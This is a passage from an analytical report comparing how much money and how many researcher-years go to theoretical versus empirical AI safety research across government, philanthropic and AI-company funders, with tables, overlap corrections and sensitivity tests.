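|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | 79.1 | four years | 19.8 | 1.2–3.4 | 19.8 |
| Alignment Project | 36.2 | two years | 18.1 | 4.2–11.3 | 6.0–13.6 |
| LawZero, donations | over 35 | 21 months | 20 | 2–8 | 20 |
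| LawZero, Canada and Germany | up to 216 | three to five years (assumed) | 43–72 | 3–8 | 43–72 |
| Smaller theory groups and public programmes | various | various | 33–50 | 6.1–17.9 | 29.5–48.1 |
| Coefficient Giving, technical grants of 2025 | 157 | two years (assumed) | 78.5 | 1.0–5.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Resolution | 108–160 | three years (assumed) | 36–53 | 12–36 | 36–53 |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | 10 | two years (assumed) | 5 | 2.5–5 | 5 |
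| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | two years (assumed) | 5 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Redwood Research | over 70 | two years | 35 | about 0 | about 0 |
| FAR.AI | over 30 | three years | 10 | about 0 | about 0 |
| UK AISI, own budget | 80 | one year | 80 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Anthropic | none published | one year | 500–3,500 | 0–15 | 0–15 |
| OpenAI | none published | one year | 125–2,100 | 0–15 | 0–15 |
| Google DeepMind | none published | one year | 50–1,400 | 3–15 | 3–15 |

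The totals below leave out the Canadian and German commitment to LawZero because it is an upper limit with no published period and would largely pay for the same theorists as the donations. The sensitivity tests show its effect.

Two overlaps reduce the theory total. Some of LawZero's donors already appear elsewhere in the comparison, so only $0.3–4.6 million of its $2–8 million a year adds to the total. Coefficient Giving also supports several of the smaller groups and programmes, which takes off another $1.1–2.6 million. Both deductions are probably too large, because the narrow count for Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants does not include all the grants being deducted.

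| | Narrow count, per year | Broad count, per year |
|---|---|---|
| All theory streams outside the companies | 29.5–88.7 | 118.4–168.5 |
| After removing LawZero's overlap | 27.8–85.3 | 101.3–159.9 |
| After removing the smaller groups' overlap | 26.7–82.7 | 97.8–154.6 |
| With the three companies added | 29.7–127.7 | 100.8–199.6 |

OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project is not counted twice, because the estimate for OpenAI covers only its own staff and computing. Other partners' contributions may be counted twice, but those partners have not published the amounts. On the empirical side, nearly all of FAR.AI's money is already included in Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants, so FAR.AI adds only about $0.4 million a year.

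More than half of the $82.7 million at the upper end comes from DARPA's AIQ and from Resolution, whose figures both rest on guesses.

### From headline sums to a ratio

Comparing headline sums can be misleading even when both programmes fund theory. In July 2025 Transformer wrote that the Alignment Project's first £15 million "pales in comparison" to ARIA's £59 million. The Alignment Project has since grown, and on the narrow count it now funds about three times as much theory each year as ARIA's programme.

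The headline sums for ARIA's programme, the Alignment Project and LawZero's donations total about $150 million. That is about a quarter of the $554 million that surveyed donors gave to AI safety in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The $150 million covers several years and a lot of engineering, while the $554 million covers one year and includes policy work and training.

| Comparison | First sum | Second sum | First as a share of second |
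|---|---|---|---|
| Three programmes' headline sums, and all AI safety philanthropy in 2025 | $150 million | $554 million | 27% |
| The same programmes, annualised | $58 million | $554 million | 10% |
| Annualised, and donors' technical grants only | $58 million | $200–240 million | 24–29% |
| Narrow count, and donors' technical grants only | $7–23 million | $200–240 million | 3–11% |
| All theory outside the companies, and all technical research outside them in 2026 | $27–83 million | $442–636 million | 4–19% |
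| All theory, and all technical research including the companies | $30–128 million | $3.1 billion | 1–4% |

Two sensible corrections nearly cancel out, since annualising lowers the ratio and removing policy grants raises it. Counting only theory then cuts the ratio by more than half.

The second sum in the fifth row covers theory as well as experiments. It includes the $350–510 million that researchers should receive from donors in 2026. UK AISI's own empirical work adds $40–64 million, the Alignment Project adds $18 million, and ARIA's programme adds $20 million. The remaining $14–24 million comes from AIQ and the National Science Foundation's safety programme.

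The last row adds the middle estimates for the three companies, which come to about $2.5 billion. Theory's share could be as high as 11% with the low estimates and as low as 0.4% with the high ones.

### What a 6% share is worth

If a company gives safety research 6% of its R&D compute, it spends $150 million on safety out of every $2.5 billion of R&D compute. That equals the three programmes' combined headline sums, so how long the company takes to match them depends on how quickly it spends $2.5 billion.

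Sacra, a private-company research firm, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that R&D accounted for most of these costs in the first half of the year, and serving customers for less than a third. If R&D's share was also between half and two-thirds in the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on compute and infrastructure for R&D every five to seven weeks.

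Third-quarter spending may overstate the usual pace, because Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. Spending the same amount at the first half's rate would have taken 11–14 weeks. At either rate, one company spends as much on safety experiments in a few months as three of the best-known programmes with a formal approach announced in funding for several years.

These figures also suggest that the earlier estimate for Anthropic was slightly low. If the fourth quarter costs as much as the third, compute for 2026 will total $28.7 billion. If 60% of that goes to R&D and 6% of the R&D share goes to safety, Anthropic's total safety spending would be about $1.6 billion instead of $1.4 billion. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, so the tables keep the original figure.

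The 6% figure comes from a single week. The same disclosure includes a 12% figure, given above as safety's share of the R&D that AI systems carry out themselves. That figure is probably the share of all R&D compute that AI-driven research uses, which is how EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it. The 12% figure is therefore no reason to think that safety's share is higher than 6%.

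Anthropic's R&D compute costs about $14.9 billion a year in the middle case. Safety's share of that would have to be only 0.2–0.6%, rather than the estimated 6%, for Anthropic's spending on safety compute to equal all theory funding outside the companies.

The gap is recent. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. If R&D took 55% of that and safety took 6% of the R&D share, safety experiments used about $14 million of compute that year. Safeguarded AI, which ARIA announced soon afterwards, has a budget of nearly $20 million a year. That was large by 2023 standards, but a theory budget would have had to quadruple every year to grow as fast as Anthropic's compute spending.

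### One assumption at a time

The middle of the theory range is $79 million a year, or 2.6% of the $3.1 billion. Each row below changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | Less favourable to theory | More favourable to theory |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero counts as all empirical, or as all theory with the government money included | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| None, or all, of the £18 million that ARIA moved to tooling pays for theory | 2.5% | 2.7% |
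| Resolution loses, or receives, its conditional $52 million | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Resolution's work is all experiment, or all theory | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| AI mathematics stays out, or its grants count as theory | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| The companies' spending is at its high, or its low, estimate | 1.0% | 6.5% |

The cancelled ARIA grant hardly affects the result, although it attracted a lot of attention. Even if all the relocated money paid for theorems, it would add only about $5 million a year to the middle estimate.

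LawZero's classification matters more because the government commitment is large. Counting all of LawZero's money as theory would nearly double theory's share, but it would also treat data centres and trained models as theoretical work, which is hard to defend.

Including AI mathematics could also raise theory's share, but only if venture capital is counted. Adding the annualised investment in Harmonic to the grants would bring the share to about 6%.

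The companies' spending affects theory's share the most, and much of that spending is compute. Counting only staff costs for the companies would raise theory's share from 2.6% to 5.3%, and leaving the companies out altogether would raise it to about 10%.

Theory's share would be about 26% under the assumptions most favourable to it, and no reasonable set of assumptions brings it to half. The 26% figure uses the top of the range for theory and the bottom of the range for the companies, and it counts LawZero, Resolution, the mathematics grants and Harmonic entirely as theory.

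### Who pays, and for how long

| Case | Main payers | Money lasts until | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | British government | end of 2027 | 6–17% |
| Alignment Project | British government, OpenAI and other partners | about early 2028 | 23–62% |
| LawZero | donors, then Canada and Germany | March 2027, then three to five more years (assumed) | 10–40%, then 4–17% |
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | about mid-2029 (assumed) | a third to two-thirds |
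| UK AISI's own work | British government | early 2030 | under 3% |
| Anthropic | customers and investors | no fixed date | up to about 1% |

ARIA's programme, the Alignment Project, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute's first grant and the 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences should all end at about the same time, by mid-2028. Together they provide about 30% of theory funding outside the companies. If nobody renews them and everything else continues, Resolution, which has a single funder, will account for about 60% of the remaining funding.

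Empirical work depends less on individual grants. UK AISI has a planned budget for several more years, and the companies can pay for safety from revenue or from money already raised. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the company's share prospectus (Parekh, 2026). That would cover more than 90 years of safety research at the middle estimate. But Anthropic has committed about $800 billion to future compute, and no outside donor or contract is known to protect its safety budget. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team within a year of publicly promising to support it.

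The two sides may also come to depend on the same wealth. Sacra reports that Anthropic recorded charges of about $2 billion for matching donations in the third quarter, more than 12 times Resolution's full grant. The donations could go to any cause, from global health to AI safety. If even a few per cent reached theorists, AI companies would indirectly become some of the largest funders of theoretical work.

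Several programmes have moved away from theory. MIRI has moved furthest, and theorists will probably make up a smaller share of LawZero as it grows. ARIA may fund somewhat more theory than it first planned, but most of its newer money pays for tools and verified software.

One likely reason is that theory is hard to expand quickly. A director with an extra $20 million can spend it on engineers and chips within a year, but finding 60 more good theorists could take much longer. ARC shifted toward theory, but only by separating from its evaluations team.

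### Researcher-years

If theorists cost much less than experimenters, comparing the two sides in dollars makes theory look smaller than it is. Counting researcher-years, each equal to one person's full-time work for a year, removes most of this problem.

The next table converts the narrow counts into dollars at $200,000 per theorist for the two British programmes and $300,000 elsewhere, including overheads. For Resolution, it counts a third to two-thirds of the 40–80 staff planned within two years as theorists. The figure for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute is based on the assumption that 30 professors each work for half a year and that half to all of the work is theoretical.

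| Stream | Theorists' researcher-years, per year |
|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | 6–17 |
| Alignment Project | 21–57 |
| LawZero | 7–27 |
| Smaller groups and public programmes | 20–60 |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants and Schmidt Sciences | 5–24 |
| Resolution | 13–53 |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | 8–15 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2–30 |
| Total after removing overlap | 73–263 |

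*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is the best starting point for the empirical side because it lists its 620 technical safety staff by organisation. Removing the three companies, UK AISI and the groups that do theory leaves 447 people. At the survey's growth rate of 21% a year, that would be about 540 by September 2026. Adding 635 people at the companies (the total of the middle estimates) and 100 at UK AISI gives about 1,275.

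With 168 theorists, the middle of the range, theory has about 12% of the researcher-years. The extremes are 4% and 23%.

This method probably overstates theory's share, because it counts theorists from grants but most experimenters from organisations' staff. Many academics who run experiments don't belong to a safety organisation. A university researcher in technical safety who commented on the survey thought it missed a large part of the field for this reason. An estimate based on spending, at $400,000 per person, puts the number of experimenters outside the companies at about 1,200, compared with 640 from the staff count. This lowers theory's share to about 8%.

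The survey alone gives a lower figure. ARC, CORAL, Dovetail Research, Orthogonal and ARIA together have 13 staff, or 2% of the total. Adding everyone at Timaeus, Simplex, LawZero and Principles of Intelligence raises this to 38 people, or 6%. But the survey dates from September 2025, before the Alignment Project made its awards and before Resolution existed. It also lists only one person for ARIA, whose programme was paying for 22 theory projects, mostly at other organisations.

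The survey does show that pure theory had become a small field. Of the 23 people it lists at theory organisations, ten were at MIRI until 2024, when the survey marks MIRI's technical work as closed. A single large grant could therefore change the number of theorists considerably while barely affecting the dollar comparison.

Funding totals understate the size of the theoretical side, because theory's share of researchers is probably three to five times its share of money. But experimenters still outnumber theorists by roughly eight or ten to one.

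Researcher-years are also becoming a less reliable measure. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. An experimenter who directs many AI agents may now produce several times as much as one who worked alone a year ago. The same may soon be true of theorists, but the companies have far more compute to give their staff.

### What money can and cannot show

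Anthropic has made an argument for each side of this dispute. It warns that compute is a poor guide to overall safety effort, which supports counting people instead. Yet Wheatley reports that Anthropic tracks compute partly because the way developers allocate it shows where they are concentrating their efforts. Both arguments concern safety as a whole, but they apply equally well to theory.

Olson avoids the problem by counting people. She still concludes that companies neglect safety, since the staff who work on it "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Her count does not measure how those people divide their time between theory and experiment.

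Suppose a funder thinks theory and experiments are equally promising and hires ten people for each. A theorist costs $0.3 million a year, and an experimenter costs $1.5 million plus $2.5 million for compute. Theory then gets $3 million out of $43 million, or 7%. An outsider who saw only the budget would wrongly conclude the funder had little faith in theory.

However, one theorist costs less than a tenth as much as one experimenter, so a funder that valued the two groups equally would keep hiring theorists until it ran out of good candidates or thought another would add little. A low share of spending for theory therefore suggests that funders either doubt the value of more theory or can't find people to do it.

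The Alignment Project provides some evidence about which explanation is right. OpenAI's money went to proposals the fund's reviewers had already approved, so at least in that round, money was scarcer than good proposals. But not all of those proposals were theoretical, and the reviewers may have set a lower standard than Resolution would for permanent staff.

Changes in a funder's grants are better evidence of its expectations than its budget in any one year. Theory made up an estimated 1–7% of Coefficient Giving's technical commitments in 2025 and perhaps 15–32% in 2026. Theorists did not become that much more expensive in a year, so the increase probably reflects greater confidence in theory, or at least in the people who founded Resolution.

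The low share of companies' safety spending that goes to theory is harder to interpret. Their access to frontier models is a good reason to specialise in experiments, even if they think theory is valuable. But OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project was only about 1% of its estimated safety spending for one year. A company that expected theory to solve a large part of the problem would probably have paid for more of it.

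### Cheaper proofs

AI systems that can write proofs may change both measures. For example, verifying the seL4 kernel took 27 person-years, which would cost $5.4 million at $200,000 per person-year. If AI did nine-tenths of that work at negligible cost, the total would fall to about $0.5 million, and the original budget could pay for ten such projects.

A constant share of spending would then buy much more theory. But no funder publishes what it pays per theorem or per verified program, so there is no direct way to tell how far costs have fallen. The clearest evidence comes from decisions such as ARIA's cancellation of a machine-learning grant and Resolution's plan to automate much of its mathematics.

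Automation may also make theory groups resemble experimental ones more closely. After paying 60 staff, Resolution would have $6–23 million a year, or 17–43% of the annual sum, for computing and other costs. Counting its researchers would then understate its effort, as it does for Anthropic.

Some of the savings may come from the AI companies. In ARIA's interview about the change of course, Dalrymple suggested that the companies could train models on the programme's open-source tools. These models would be better at using the tools, which would also benefit the theorists. The companies would record the cost as capabilities research, so it would appear in neither column of the comparison.

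Making proofs easier to produce won't remove the need for people who can choose good definitions. If proofs come to require almost no effort while such people remain scarce, the number of theorems will be a poor measure of progress, and the number of experienced theorists may matter more than their budgets or compute.
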